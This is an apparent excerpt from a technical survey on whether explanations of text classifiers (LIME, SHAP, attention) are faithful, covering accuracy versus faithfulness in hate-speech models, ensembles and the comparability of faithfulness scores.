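The two most accurate of the four models have the lowest comprehensiveness scores. BERTimbau, the most accurate, ranks third on comprehensiveness and last on sufficiency. PTT5, the second most accurate, ranks last on comprehensiveness but first on sufficiency. On each score, the models rank in the same order under both explanation methods.

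The abstract's conclusion that the best classifiers "failed to provide faithful rationales" is too strong. Deleting BERTimbau's SHAP rationale lowers the probability of "offensive" by 0.65 on average, and keeping only the rationale lowers it by about 0.02. Those are respectable scores, though the other two models score much higher on comprehensiveness.

Because no probability can exceed 1, DistilBERTimbau's score of 0.948 means that it gave "offensive" an average probability of at most 0.05 once the rationale was removed. For BERTimbau, that average could be as high as 0.35. Salles and colleagues suggest that low comprehensiveness means the rationale left out important words. Another possibility is that BERTimbau detects hostility in the rest of the comment, as Model A did with the second insult in the earlier example. We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right.

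Rationale length does not explain the order. LIME selected an average of 5.3 to 5.6 tokens for every model. Under SHAP, PTT5 had the longest rationales (10.0 tokens) and the lowest comprehensiveness, although deleting more words normally raises this score.

Salles and colleagues also compared the 50 most important tokens for each combination of model and method. The lists from LIME and SHAP tended to be more alike when both methods explained the same classifier. This suggests the differences in the table come largely from the models.

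A rank correlation puts a number on how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models, with *d* as the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

BERTimbau ranks first on accuracy and third on SHAP comprehensiveness, PTT5 second and fourth, DistilBERTimbau third and first, and mBERT fourth and second. Each model's two ranks differ by two, so the squared differences sum to 16 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. Between accuracy and sufficiency, where lower scores are better, ρ = −0.2.

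Four models are too few for −0.6 to mean much. Of the 24 possible ways to order them, 5 give a correlation of −0.6 or lower, so chance alone would produce a result this negative about one time in five. The −0.2 correlation is even weaker evidence, because all the sufficiency scores are close to zero and the ranking depends on differences of about two percentage points.

The accuracy ranking is also uncertain near the top. BERTimbau misclassified 59 of the 700 test comments and DistilBERTimbau misclassified 70, a difference of 11. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same texts, uses only the comments that one model got right and the other got wrong. A difference of 11 is significant at the 5% level only if there were no more than about 30 such comments, so the two models would have to share most of their mistakes. PTT5 leads DistilBERTimbau by only three comments.

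The comparison between BERTimbau and mBERT is firmer. BERTimbau classifies 29 more comments correctly, a lead that is statistically significant regardless of how the two models' mistakes overlap. But mBERT's SHAP comprehensiveness is higher by 0.29, a difference far too large to come from the choice of 350 comments. For these two trained models on this dataset, the more accurate one therefore has clearly lower comprehensiveness. The paper reports only one result for each model, so it is unclear whether retrained copies would show the same gap.

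### A 2026 comparison in which faithfulness follows accuracy

Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT on two English datasets, one of 50,000 film reviews averaging 231 tokens and the other of 24,783 tweets averaging 21 tokens. For the tweets, the models had to separate hate speech from everything else, including merely offensive language.

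Their faithfulness score is close to comprehensiveness, and they did not measure sufficiency. They replaced the one, three or five highest-scoring tokens with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word, and measured the average absolute change in the model's probability over 200 test texts. Because they used the absolute change, a rise in probability also counts as faithful.

| Model | Accuracy, reviews (%) | Change, reviews (SHAP / attention) | Accuracy, tweets (%) | Change, tweets (SHAP / attention) |
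|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 95.6 | 49.3 / 33.2 | 91.3 | 39.8 / 25.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 | 47.1 / 31.7 | 89.7 | 37.4 / 23.5 |
| BERT | 92.8 | 42.7 / 28.4 | 87.4 | 33.8 / 21.3 |
| DistilBERT | 91.3 | 38.5 / 26.1 | 85.1 | 30.2 / 19.7 |

The table shows changes in percentage points when five tokens are masked. On both datasets and with both methods, the models rank in the same order by faithfulness as by accuracy. The two rankings also match when one or three tokens are masked, so all 12 rank correlations are 1.

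The abstract nevertheless says that "superior predictive performance does not necessarily correspond to higher explanation faithfulness". This may well be true in general, but the table contains no example of it. Someone who read only the abstract could easily count the paper as evidence of a conflict between accuracy and faithfulness that its faithfulness results don't show.

A separate score for "cross-domain consistency", however, fell as accuracy rose. To measure it, Firmawan and Darnoto wrote 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", and compared how the explanations ranked the words in them. With SHAP, consistency was 0.55 for DeBERTa, the most accurate model, 0.58 for RoBERTa, 0.61 for BERT and 0.64 for DistilBERT, the least accurate. Attention gave lower scores in the same order.

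It is unclear what this score measures. The paper defines it as the correlation between the SHAP ranking and the attention ranking of the same words, which would give one number for each fine-tuned model. But the results list one number for SHAP and another for attention. Perhaps each number compares the explanations from the film-review version of a model with those from its hate-speech version.

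If so, a low score isn't necessarily a fault, since a sentiment classifier and a hate-speech classifier may rely on different words in the same sentence. Either way, the score doesn't measure whether an explanation describes the model that produced it.

The tweet results have a more serious problem. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so a program that always answered "not hate" would be 94.2% accurate, and all four models are less accurate than that. A useful classifier can also fall below 94.2% if it catches many hateful tweets but also raises false alarms, and macro-F1 would normally show whether that had happened.

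But the reported F1 scores don't fit the description of the data. A test set of 4,957 tweets with 5.8% hate speech has about 287 hateful tweets, and an accuracy of 91.3% means about 431 mistakes. Even if DeBERTa caught every hateful tweet and all its mistakes were false alarms, its macro-F1 would be only 0.76, but the paper reports 0.898. Either the test set had a different balance from the one described or some of the figures are wrong, so the study's results on film reviews are more reliable than those on tweets.

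Even there, the perfect ordering is weaker evidence than it looks. DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ by 2.2 points on 200 reviews. If the change varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for such a score, each average has a standard error of about 2 points, nearly as large as the gap. The 12 correlations are also far from independent, because they come from the same four models and the top five tokens include the top three.

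Model size is also confounded with accuracy. DeBERTa has 184 million parameters, RoBERTa 125 million, BERT 110 million and DistilBERT 66 million, so ranking them by size, accuracy or faithfulness gives the same order. In the Portuguese study, however, the smallest model had the highest comprehensiveness and the largest had the lowest. Faithfulness evidently doesn't consistently rise or fall with either size or accuracy.

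### Hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English

Testing the same models on several datasets can help show whether their faithfulness order changes when their accuracy order does. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) provide a small example in *X-MuTeST*. They mainly aimed to develop a new training method, but they first fine-tuned two standard models, XLM-R and MuRIL, on hate speech in three languages. XLM-R covers about 100 languages, while MuRIL specialises in Indian ones. In every case, the rationale was the five tokens that LIME ranked highest.

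| Language | Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | MuRIL | 0.860 | 0.668 | 0.129 |
| Telugu | XLM-R | 0.793 | 0.647 | 0.309 |
| Hindi | XLM-R | 0.854 | 0.665 | 0.730 |
| Hindi | MuRIL | 0.827 | 0.559 | 0.552 |
| English | MuRIL | 0.831 | 0.737 | 0.090 |
| English | XLM-R | 0.822 | 0.650 | 0.124 |

The more accurate model also has the higher comprehensiveness in all three languages. MuRIL leads on both measures in Telugu and English, and XLM-R leads on both in Hindi. Since the leading model varies by language, comprehensiveness here can't be a fixed property of the architecture. The n-gram explanation method that Rehman and colleagues developed favors the same model in each language.

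Sufficiency agrees with accuracy in Telugu and English but not in Hindi, where XLM-R's score of 0.730 is remarkably bad. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency in Hindi add up to about 1.4. By the formula in the previous section, a sum above 1 means that the rationale and the rest of the comment depended on each other, so neither the five rationale words nor the remaining text was enough for the model on its own.

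Three agreements out of three would happen by chance one time in eight. The two English models differ in accuracy by only about 8 comments in a test set of about 950. The pattern is suggestive, but two models per language are too few to establish a rule.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more models, but all of them learned from human rationales, and the explanations are attention weights. Of the ten variants tested on HateXplain, the one with the highest macro-F1, which also ties for the highest accuracy, has the highest comprehensiveness. Of the nine tested on the Portuguese dataset, the most accurate ranks seventh on comprehensiveness and eighth on sufficiency.

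### Evidence from other text tasks

Outside hate speech, few studies report both accuracy and faithfulness for several models. One of the more informative is still a 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, in which explanations of a small convolutional network were usually more faithful than those of the more accurate Transformer.

On film reviews, two different measures give opposite answers about whether SHAP explains BERT or RoBERTa better. Zafar and colleagues masked words in SHAP's order and counted how many it took to change the model's label. RoBERTa took more words than BERT, which favors BERT. Firmawan and Darnoto masked a fixed number of the tokens SHAP ranked highest, five at most, and measured how much the model's probability changed. It changed more for RoBERTa, which favors RoBERTa.

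*A Benchmark Dataset And LLMs Comparison For NFR Classification With Explainable AI* (2025) compares models that classify software requirements about qualities such as security or speed. Gemma-2 was strong on the classification measures but slightly behind Phi-3 on "hit rate", which measures how well LIME explanations found the key features of a requirement. RoBERTa was worst on both. The hit rate seems closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, so the result adds little here.

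*NeuroFaith* (2025) tested language models that write explanations of their own answers. It found signs on news and legal texts that faithfulness may rise with accuracy, but no steady improvement with model size. Those explanations are sentences, not word scores, and they are tested differently.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) provides newer evidence on stability, which Firmawan and Darnoto's consistency score seems meant to capture. It measured how often a small change to a text altered its top-ranked word. The rate was 47.5% for BERT and 46.5% for RoBERTa, but averaged 12.5% for much larger generative models, and it fell as those models grew. So the smaller models had the least stable explanations, whereas Firmawan and Darnoto found the highest consistency in their smallest model. But stability doesn't establish faithfulness, since an explanation method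 that always highlighted the first word of a text would be perfectly stable under most edits.

Results can change with the task even when the model and the explanation method stay the same. Basu and Chakraborty compared gradient explanations of the language model Llama 3.1 with randomly chosen words. The gradient explanations beat the random words 97.2% of the time on judging how two sentences relate, but only 46.0% of the time on sentences from film reviews and 42.2% on news topics, both worse than random. In one film-review example, the gradients highlighted function words at the start of the sentence rather than the words that carried the sentiment. A model's faithfulness ranking on one dataset may be a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

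### Few models and one training run each

The rank correlations between accuracy and faithfulness range from perfect agreement to complete reversal. Positive values in this table mean that more accurate models had better faithfulness scores.

| Comparison | Models | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, English | 6 | LIME | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| Arshad and Shahzad, Urdu | 3 | SHAP | 1.00 | −1.00 |
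| Salles and colleagues, Portuguese | 4 | SHAP | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Firmawan and Darnoto, film reviews | 4 | SHAP | 1.00 | not measured |
| Firmawan and Darnoto, tweets | 4 | SHAP | 1.00 | not measured |
| Muscato and colleagues, English | 10 | Attention | 0.23 | −0.57 |
| Muscato and colleagues, Portuguese | 9 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.38 |

No value in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and with four, even a perfect correlation is not significant. Averaging the rows would not help much, because the studies use different scores and some share a dataset or pretrained models.

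Comprehensiveness scores improve with accuracy more often than not, while sufficiency scores more often worsen. A general conflict between accuracy and faithful explanation is therefore unlikely, since it should worsen both scores. A simpler explanation may be that more accurate models are often more confident, so their probabilities can fall further in both tests. A larger fall improves the comprehensiveness score but worsens the sufficiency score.

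Having too few training runs is harder to fix after the fact. Each of these studies reports one set of results per model, and two of them, by Firmawan and Darnoto and by Muscato and colleagues, fixed a single random seed. In the French news experiments, copies of one model with nearly equal accuracy often had different explanations for the same text. Nobody has published how much comprehensiveness varies between copies of the models in the table, so we can't tell whether BERTimbau's low score is typical of the model or specific to the one copy that Salles and colleagues trained.

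In existing results, the most accurate model is sometimes the most faithfully explained, but not always. DeBERTa was both in its group on film reviews, while BERTimbau was the most accurate in its group but had much lower comprehensiveness than two of the other models. To find out which case is more typical, researchers would need to train a dozen or more models several times each, on several datasets, and report how much the faithfulness scores vary between training runs of the same model.

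## Are ensembles harder to explain faithfully than single models?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several classifiers into one, and it is often more accurate than any of them. When it averages their probabilities, explaining the ensemble exactly with word scores is no harder than explaining each member exactly. The ensemble still tends to get worse comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, because its members often rely on different words and a short rationale can't include them all. There is little direct evidence from text, so these claims are based mostly on arithmetic and on studies of images and tabular data.

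### Averaging, voting and stacking

Averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities. Suppose a comment is offensive, so the ideal probability is 1, and three members give it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. The average probability is 0.6, and its squared error is only 0.16. The saving of 0.06 equals the variance of the three probabilities. For any *k* members with probabilities *fₘ*, average *f̄* and true label *y*,

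$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{k}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The last term measures how much the members disagree. It can't be negative, so the averaged prediction never has a larger squared error than the mean squared error of its members. Its error can be larger than the best member's on a particular text, as it is here, but no member is best on every text. Nabil, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *NSU_MILab at BLP-2025 Task 1*, averaged the probabilities of four Transformer models for Bangla hate speech and reported a consistent gain.

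In majority voting, each member turns its probability into a label, and the most common label wins. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them are right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of texts. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time. Real classifiers trained on the same data usually fall in between.

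Stacking trains another model, often called a stacker or meta-learner, to turn the members' outputs into a final prediction. The stacker can learn that one member is usually too confident or that another is reliable only on certain cases. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) took the common precaution of splitting the training data into five parts and having each member predict every part after training on the other four. Without this step, the stacker would learn from predictions on cases that the members had partly memorised, and would give those predictions too much weight.

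### Shapley values and the average

Write the ensemble as a weighted average, *f̄ = Σ wₘfₘ*. Adding word *i* to a subset *S* of the other words changes the output by

$$\bar f(S\cup\{i\})-\bar f(S)=\sum_m w_m\big[f_m(S\cup\{i\})-f_m(S)\big]$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such changes over all subsets, and the weights depend only on the number of words. They are therefore the same for every model, which gives

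$$\phi_i(\bar f)=\sum_m w_m\,\phi_i(f_m)$$

If an ensemble averages its members' outputs with equal weights, a word's Shapley value in the ensemble is the average of its Shapley values in the members. Someone who has already explained each member this way can explain the ensemble without running any model again.

The members have to use the same list of words and the same way of making a word absent. Different BERT-type models split words into different pieces, so the usual remedy is to treat whole words as the players. Kernel SHAP also has to sample the same subsets for every member for the equality to hold exactly.

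LIME's coefficients for an ensemble that averages its members' outputs are also the average of the members' coefficients, provided LIME uses the same damaged copies and the same words for every member. This holds because the coefficients come from a weighted regression and are linear in the values the regression is fitted to. The equality fails if LIME picks the best *K* words separately for each model, because the linear models then contain different words.

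Under majority voting, an ensemble's Shapley values can differ from the average of its members' values, even when all of them are computed exactly. Suppose two members flag any comment that contains "idiot" and a third flags any comment that contains "clown". In a comment with both words, the members' Shapley values (with a flag counted as 1) average 2/3 for "idiot" and 1/3 for "clown". But the vote always follows the two members that look for "idiot", so its own Shapley values are 1 for "idiot" and 0 for "clown". The difference arises when the share of votes is converted to a single label, because the Shapley values of the share itself still equal the members' average.

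Stacking obeys the rule if the stacker is linear, because each member then has a fixed weight and the members' Shapley values combine with those weights. A non-linear stacker can break the rule, because a member's influence can depend on what the others predict. For example, suppose a stacker outputs the higher of two members' probabilities. The first member gives 0.9 if "idiot" is present, the second gives 0.6 if "clown" is present, and both give 0.1 otherwise. In the ensemble, "idiot" has a Shapley value of 0.80 in a comment with only that word, but 0.55 in a comment with both words, because "clown" alone would already produce 0.6. The value of "idiot" is 0.80 in the first member and 0 in the second for both comments, so no fixed weights can turn the members' values into the ensemble's.

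A non-linear stack therefore has to be explained as a whole. Pratama and Tseng treat the members and the stacker as one function and apply SHAP to its final output. They point out that attributions from one member would describe a model that doesn't produce that output.

### Three members that each watch for one word

Suppose three classifiers each give a comment 0.9 if it contains their own word and 0.1 if it doesn't, and a comment contains all three words. If each rationale is a single word, each classifier's rationale is its own word, while the rationale for ensembles of the three can be any of those words.

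| Model | Full comment | One word deleted | One word kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single member | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Majority vote | offensive | offensive | not offensive |

Deleting the member's word lowers that member's output by 0.80 but lowers the average by only 0.27, because the other two members' outputs don't change. The member's sufficiency is a perfect 0, while the average's is 0.53. On both measures, the average looks much less faithfully explained than any of its members.

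The majority vote is still two to one after the deletion, so its label stays the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores comprehensiveness as 1 if deleting the top words changes the label and 0 if it doesn't. The vote therefore scores 0 after one deletion and 1 after two. The average gets the same scores if the threshold is 0.5, since its probability is 0.63 after one deletion and 0.37 after two.

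The ensemble can still be explained faithfully. The average's Shapley values are 0.27 for each word, and they describe its behaviour exactly for this comment and every shorter version of it. With a three-word rationale, the average has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0, which is as good as a single member with a one-word rationale. The ensemble's decision depends on more words than a single member's does. With ten such members and ten words, deleting one word would lower the average by only 0.08.

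This resembles the redundant evidence that makes a single model hard to score, except that the redundancy comes from combining the members, none of which has any on its own.

### A better-looking explanation with a lower score

Averaging can also remove a model's bad habits. Suppose each of three members starts from 0.1, adds 0.3 if a comment contains a certain insult, and adds 0.5 if it contains a filler word of its own, such as "anyway", "just" or "today". Training could produce such habits if a filler word happened to be common in the offensive examples that a member saw. Take a comment with the insult and all three fillers:

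| Model | Probability | Fall without the insult | Fall without one filler | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single member | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 (its own) | filler |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.17 | insult |

The insult adds 0.30 to every member's score, so it also adds 0.30 to the average. Each filler affects only one member, so averaging cuts its effect to a third of 0.50. With one-word rationales, a member's explanation highlights its filler and gets a comprehensiveness of 0.50, while the average's explanation highlights the insult and gets 0.30. The member also does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.30 against the average's 0.50.

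A moderator would much prefer the ensemble's explanation, which identifies the word that makes the comment offensive. The ensemble can also be more accurate. If a harmless comment contains "anyway", the member that responds to "anyway" gives it 0.60 and wrongly flags it, while the average is only 0.27. If an insulting comment contains "anyway" but neither of the other fillers, two members give it 0.40 and miss it, while the average is 0.57 and correctly flags it. In this example, averaging therefore improves accuracy and plausibility but worsens both faithfulness scores, even though the word scores are exact for every model.

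The lower scores follow from a general rule. Fix a rationale *r* and measure every model on the probability of the same category. The average's comprehensiveness on *r* is then the mean of its members' comprehensiveness on *r*. But when researchers score members separately, each member gets a rationale chosen for it. For rationales of a given length,

$$\max_r \frac{1}{k}\sum_m \text{comp}_m(r)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_m \max_r \text{comp}_m(r)$$

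The left side is the average's best score with a single rationale. The right side is the mean of the members' best scores when each has its own rationale. The two are equal only if one rationale is best for every member. The same argument works for sufficiency with the inequality reversed, so an averaged ensemble can't beat its members' mean on that metric either, though it can beat its weaker members on both.

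The rule assumes that every explanation finds the best possible rationale, but real methods often don't. If LIME chose poor words for the members and good ones for the average, the average could score above the members' mean. An averaged ensemble is therefore expected to score somewhat below that mean, and if it scores above, the explanation method probably works better on the ensemble than on its members.

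Scoring each member on its own rationale and again on the ensemble's shows what share of a gap comes from disagreement between the members. In the first example, the members average 0.80 on their own words and 0.27 on any one shared word, which is also the ensemble's score. In the second, they average 0.50 on their fillers and 0.30 on the insult, which again matches the ensemble's score. In both examples, all of the ensemble's loss therefore comes from replacing three rationales with one.

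### How hard exact explanations are to compute

"Harder to explain" can also mean that explanations take longer to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly an ideal algorithm could explain single models and voting ensembles. It covers several types of explanation, including exact Shapley values and the smallest set of features whose change could alter the prediction.

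Ensembles of decision trees are much harder to explain than single trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes/no tests, and an algorithm can find exact Shapley values for one tree in polynomial time. For a vote among many trees, the problem is #P-hard, even when each tree is very small. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

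Using only a few trees makes a tree ensemble easier to explain. A tree with 100 endpoints sorts every input into one of 100 groups, so three trees produce at most a million combinations of groups, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred trees produce up to 10²⁰⁰. But Bassan and colleagues found that explaining an ensemble of linear models is intractable in the general case, even with only two models.

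These results are consistent with the averaging rule because Bassan and colleagues study the final label of a vote. If the trees' outputs are averaged and SHAP explains that average, the ensemble's Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values, and the calculation stays fast under the same assumption that the features are independent. Explaining a forest's average probability is therefore far easier than explaining its majority label. This distinction matters for random forest and XGBoost, two tree ensembles that researchers have also applied to Portuguese hate speech.

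For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues found no such gap between one model and several. A group of networks and their vote can be rewritten as one larger network, and computing exact explanations of a single network is already intractable in the worst case. Most current text ensembles combine neural networks, so the theory gives no reason to think that they are fundamentally harder to explain than their members. Ensembles do take more computation to run, because every altered text has to pass through each member.

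### DeepHateExplainer and the problem of scoring a text ensemble

DeepHateExplainer (Karim et al., 2020) is an early attempt to measure the faithfulness of explanations for a text ensemble. The system classifies Bengali hate speech as political, personal, geopolitical or religious by combining a Bangla version of BERT, cased and uncased multilingual BERT, and XLM-RoBERTa. Karim and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-based sensitivity analysis to find the most and least important terms, then computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency to measure faithfulness.

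Such methods are harder to apply to an ensemble than LIME is, because they work inside a network. If the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its gradient is the average of their gradients, just as with Shapley values. Relevance propagation can likewise divide the credit among the members in proportion to their share of the output before passing it down to the words. Neither solution carries over to a hard vote. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the winning label, so the gradient of the vote is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers can still combine the members' heat maps, but the result describes the members' average and may be wrong about the vote, as with "idiot" and "clown".

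Even with a suitable method, one row of scores per model can't show why an ensemble scores below its members. The four networks in a system like DeepHateExplainer learned from different collections of text and may well rely on different Bengali words. A low comprehensiveness score for the ensemble could come from that disagreement or from a poor explanation of the ensemble. Scoring the members on the ensemble's rationale would distinguish between these causes.

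### Evidence from images and credit applications

Two 2026 studies outside text examine explanations of accurate ensembles. Both give weaker evidence against ensembles than a quick reading suggests.

Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each of six network architectures to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks gave a root-mean-square error of 6.04 points, against 6.65 for the best single network. The averaged predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, while the best architecture averaged 0.64. A linear stacker also did better than any single network, with an error of 6.14.

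Re Depaolini and Hasson explained an ensemble of 60 networks by covering small patches of an image and recording how much the predicted rating changed. Each masked image had to go through all 60 networks, and explaining one image took several hours, so they tested whether LIME could replace this method. LIME's linear model reproduced about 60% to 70% of the variation in the ensemble's predictions on masked images. But LIME's heat maps correlated only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps from direct masking, and they concluded that LIME was not a viable substitute.

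This doesn't show that ensembles are harder for LIME to explain, because LIME reproduced less of the variation in the individual member networks than in the ensemble, about 43% to 60% depending on the architecture. Averaging may even have helped by cancelling irregular responses that were unique to one network and that a linear model couldn't capture. The moderate agreement between the heat maps would count against ensembles only if the heat maps for single networks agreed more closely. LIME and direct masking could easily disagree about a single network too, because LIME covers irregular regions of similar color, while direct masking covers squares as small as three pixels wide.

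Pratama and Tseng predicted which borrowers would default, using 32,581 loan applications. Their stack uses a small neural network to combine the predictions of four tree-based models and another neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random borrower who repays. The stack reached 0.954, and the best competing model, a random forest, reached 0.940. At the thresholds they chose, the stack caught six more of the 1,422 defaults and turned down four fewer good applicants than the random forest.

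They then passed the combined SHAP and LIME scores to a small language model, which wrote a short explanation for each applicant. They audited the case of an applicant who had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The stack predicted a 94% probability of default. The written explanation gave age, income and the venture as reasons for the high risk, but the scores showed that all three lowered it. The explanation didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect.

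The error arose after the ensemble's prediction and the attribution step, when the language model reversed the correct signs it had received. It could have done the same with scores from a single model. One audited case also can't show how often this happens. Pratama and Tseng suggest automatically checking that each factor in the text was in the input and has the right direction, and using a fixed template when the check fails.

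Combining language models may reduce such errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) found that using several language models together mostly made written explanations of model predictions more faithful. The number of unfaithful explanations fell in every system design built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 70B. Systems built on DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse, apparently because weaker models diluted its results, which can also happen in an ensemble of classifiers.

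In Pratama and Tseng's stacked ensemble, the choice of explanation method changed the feature ranking more than the choice of member did. Under SHAP, the five members ranked the important features in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.78, and all of them had the loan's grade and its size relative to income in their top three. For the finished stack, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation on those eight was only 0.43, and LIME's top feature was eleventh under SHAP.

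Ensemble members that share their top features, as in the credit study, can also share a rationale, so averaging them should reduce comprehensiveness only slightly. The architectures in the image study agreed weakly, so a short explanation of their average would leave out much of what each one used. Retrained text classifiers are probably between these two cases, since their top words overlapped only partly in Zafar and colleagues' tests.

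### Do ensembles give steadier explanations?

One clear advantage of ensembles is that their explanations change less with retraining. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained many copies of neural networks that differed only in the random seed or in one training example. On a German credit dataset, two copies with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Simple ensembling doubled the agreement between explanations on average across their benchmarks, none of which involved text.

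The linearity of attributions explains why. A word's score in one trained copy has a part that all copies share and a part that depends on the seed. Averaging *k* copies keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the rest by *k*. If the word scores of two single copies have a correlation of *r*, and the seed-dependent parts are independent, then two averages of *k* copies have a correlation of

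$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this is 0.81. The ten copies may still disagree as much as before, but a second set of ten would produce nearly the same average explanation.

Black and colleagues go further by letting the ensemble abstain. Their selective ensemble gives a label only if its lead in the members' votes is statistically significant. With ten members, two possible labels and a 5% significance level, at least nine members have to agree, because a split of at least eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if each member picked a label at random. Across retraining, ensembles of ten models gave fully consistent labels whenever they didn't abstain, and in most cases they abstained on 1% to 5% of the data. When the members varied a lot, abstaining also made the explanations more consistent. In content moderation, a person could review the unlabeled comments.

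An explanation that stays stable when models are retrained can still change between similar inputs. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) averaged the explanations of a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by the most similar training examples. They then changed each case slightly and measured how stable the order of the features was. On each of five tabular datasets, the averaged explanation was less stable than the most stable single-model explanation. On a wine dataset, it scored 66.7%, compared with 66.6% for the least stable model and 93.0% for the neural network.

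Vascotto and colleagues note a weakness of averaging that depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If two models give a feature a score of *v* and the third gives it −2*v*, the average is zero, although the feature matters to all three. Zero may be correct for a classifier that averages the three outputs, because the effects cancel, but it hides the most important disagreement from anyone who wants to know what each model relies on.

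Researchers can also combine several explanations of the same model. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to image classifiers and measured the performance left after masking the 20 patches that an explanation ranked highest. Lower scores are better, because masking important patches should reduce performance more. For one network on the ImageNet photo collection, the best single explanation scored 0.34, a plain average of the explanations scored 0.37, and a voting rule applied to a selected subset scored 0.30. On skin images the scores were 0.52, 0.57 and 0.48, in the same order. The selection matters, because the same voting rule applied to all ten explanations did no better than the best single one. Even with selection, voting didn't improve every measure on ImageNet.

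Xu and colleagues also tested whether combining explanations works better when the models are trained on separate parts of the data. They found no meaningful difference from training all the models on the same data. Making the models more independent therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful combined explanation, even if it improves the ensemble's accuracy.

A combined explanation is also faithful only to the combined model. Running several large networks on every comment takes a lot of compute, so a moderation team might train three classifiers, deploy one and show moderators the average explanation because it is steadier. With the three members from the filler-word example, that explanation would rank the insult first. The deployed model would still give its filler word more weight than the insult, and moderators would see no sign of this.

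## Can faithfulness scores be compared between different models?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work well for comparing several explanations of one model, but a difference in scores between two models may not come from their explanations. Both scores measure how far a model's predicted probability falls when words are removed. That drop also depends on how confident the model is, how many words it relies on and how it responds to incomplete text. Researchers have proposed a correction for each of these factors, but none is complete.

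*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* demonstrates the problem without any explanation method by scoring the same human-highlighted words for several classifiers. The words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest on five of six datasets, but their comprehensiveness was better for strong models. The comparisons of hate-speech classifiers often showed the same split between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Because this paper used the same words for every model, differences between classifiers can produce the split even without LIME or SHAP.

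### Confidence

Most neural classifiers compute log-odds first and turn them into a probability at the last step. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

$$\ell(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose deleting "idiot" moves a classifier's log-odds for "offensive" from 2 to −2. The probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.76. Doubling all the classifier's log-odds changes no labels, and the decision still depends on the same word, but the probability now falls from 0.98 to 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.96.

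Extra confidence can also lower the score. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a November 2026 audit of models that return probabilities without generating text, gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs. Deleting one sign might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. If both log-odds were doubled, the probability would fall by 0.004 instead of 0.046.

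The audit therefore measured comprehensiveness in both probability and log-odds, and the choice affected the results. On a task of sorting emergency patients into three levels of urgency, LIME beat Kernel SHAP in probability, by 0.464 to 0.453, but lost in log-odds, by 2.811 to 2.868. Across four models, a version of Kernel SHAP computed on log-odds did significantly better than the ordinary version when scored in log-odds (adjusted *p* = 0.004), but not when scored in probability (*p* = 0.606). A method designed for log-odds has an advantage when scored in log-odds, so the first result doesn't prove that this version is more faithful.

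The audit used only probability to compare models. Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.592 for Tev1-4B, 0.544 for Nimble-9B and 0.392 for Clef-Flash-9B, on 24 texts each. Clef-Flash-9B may have less faithful explanations, or its probabilities may simply move less.

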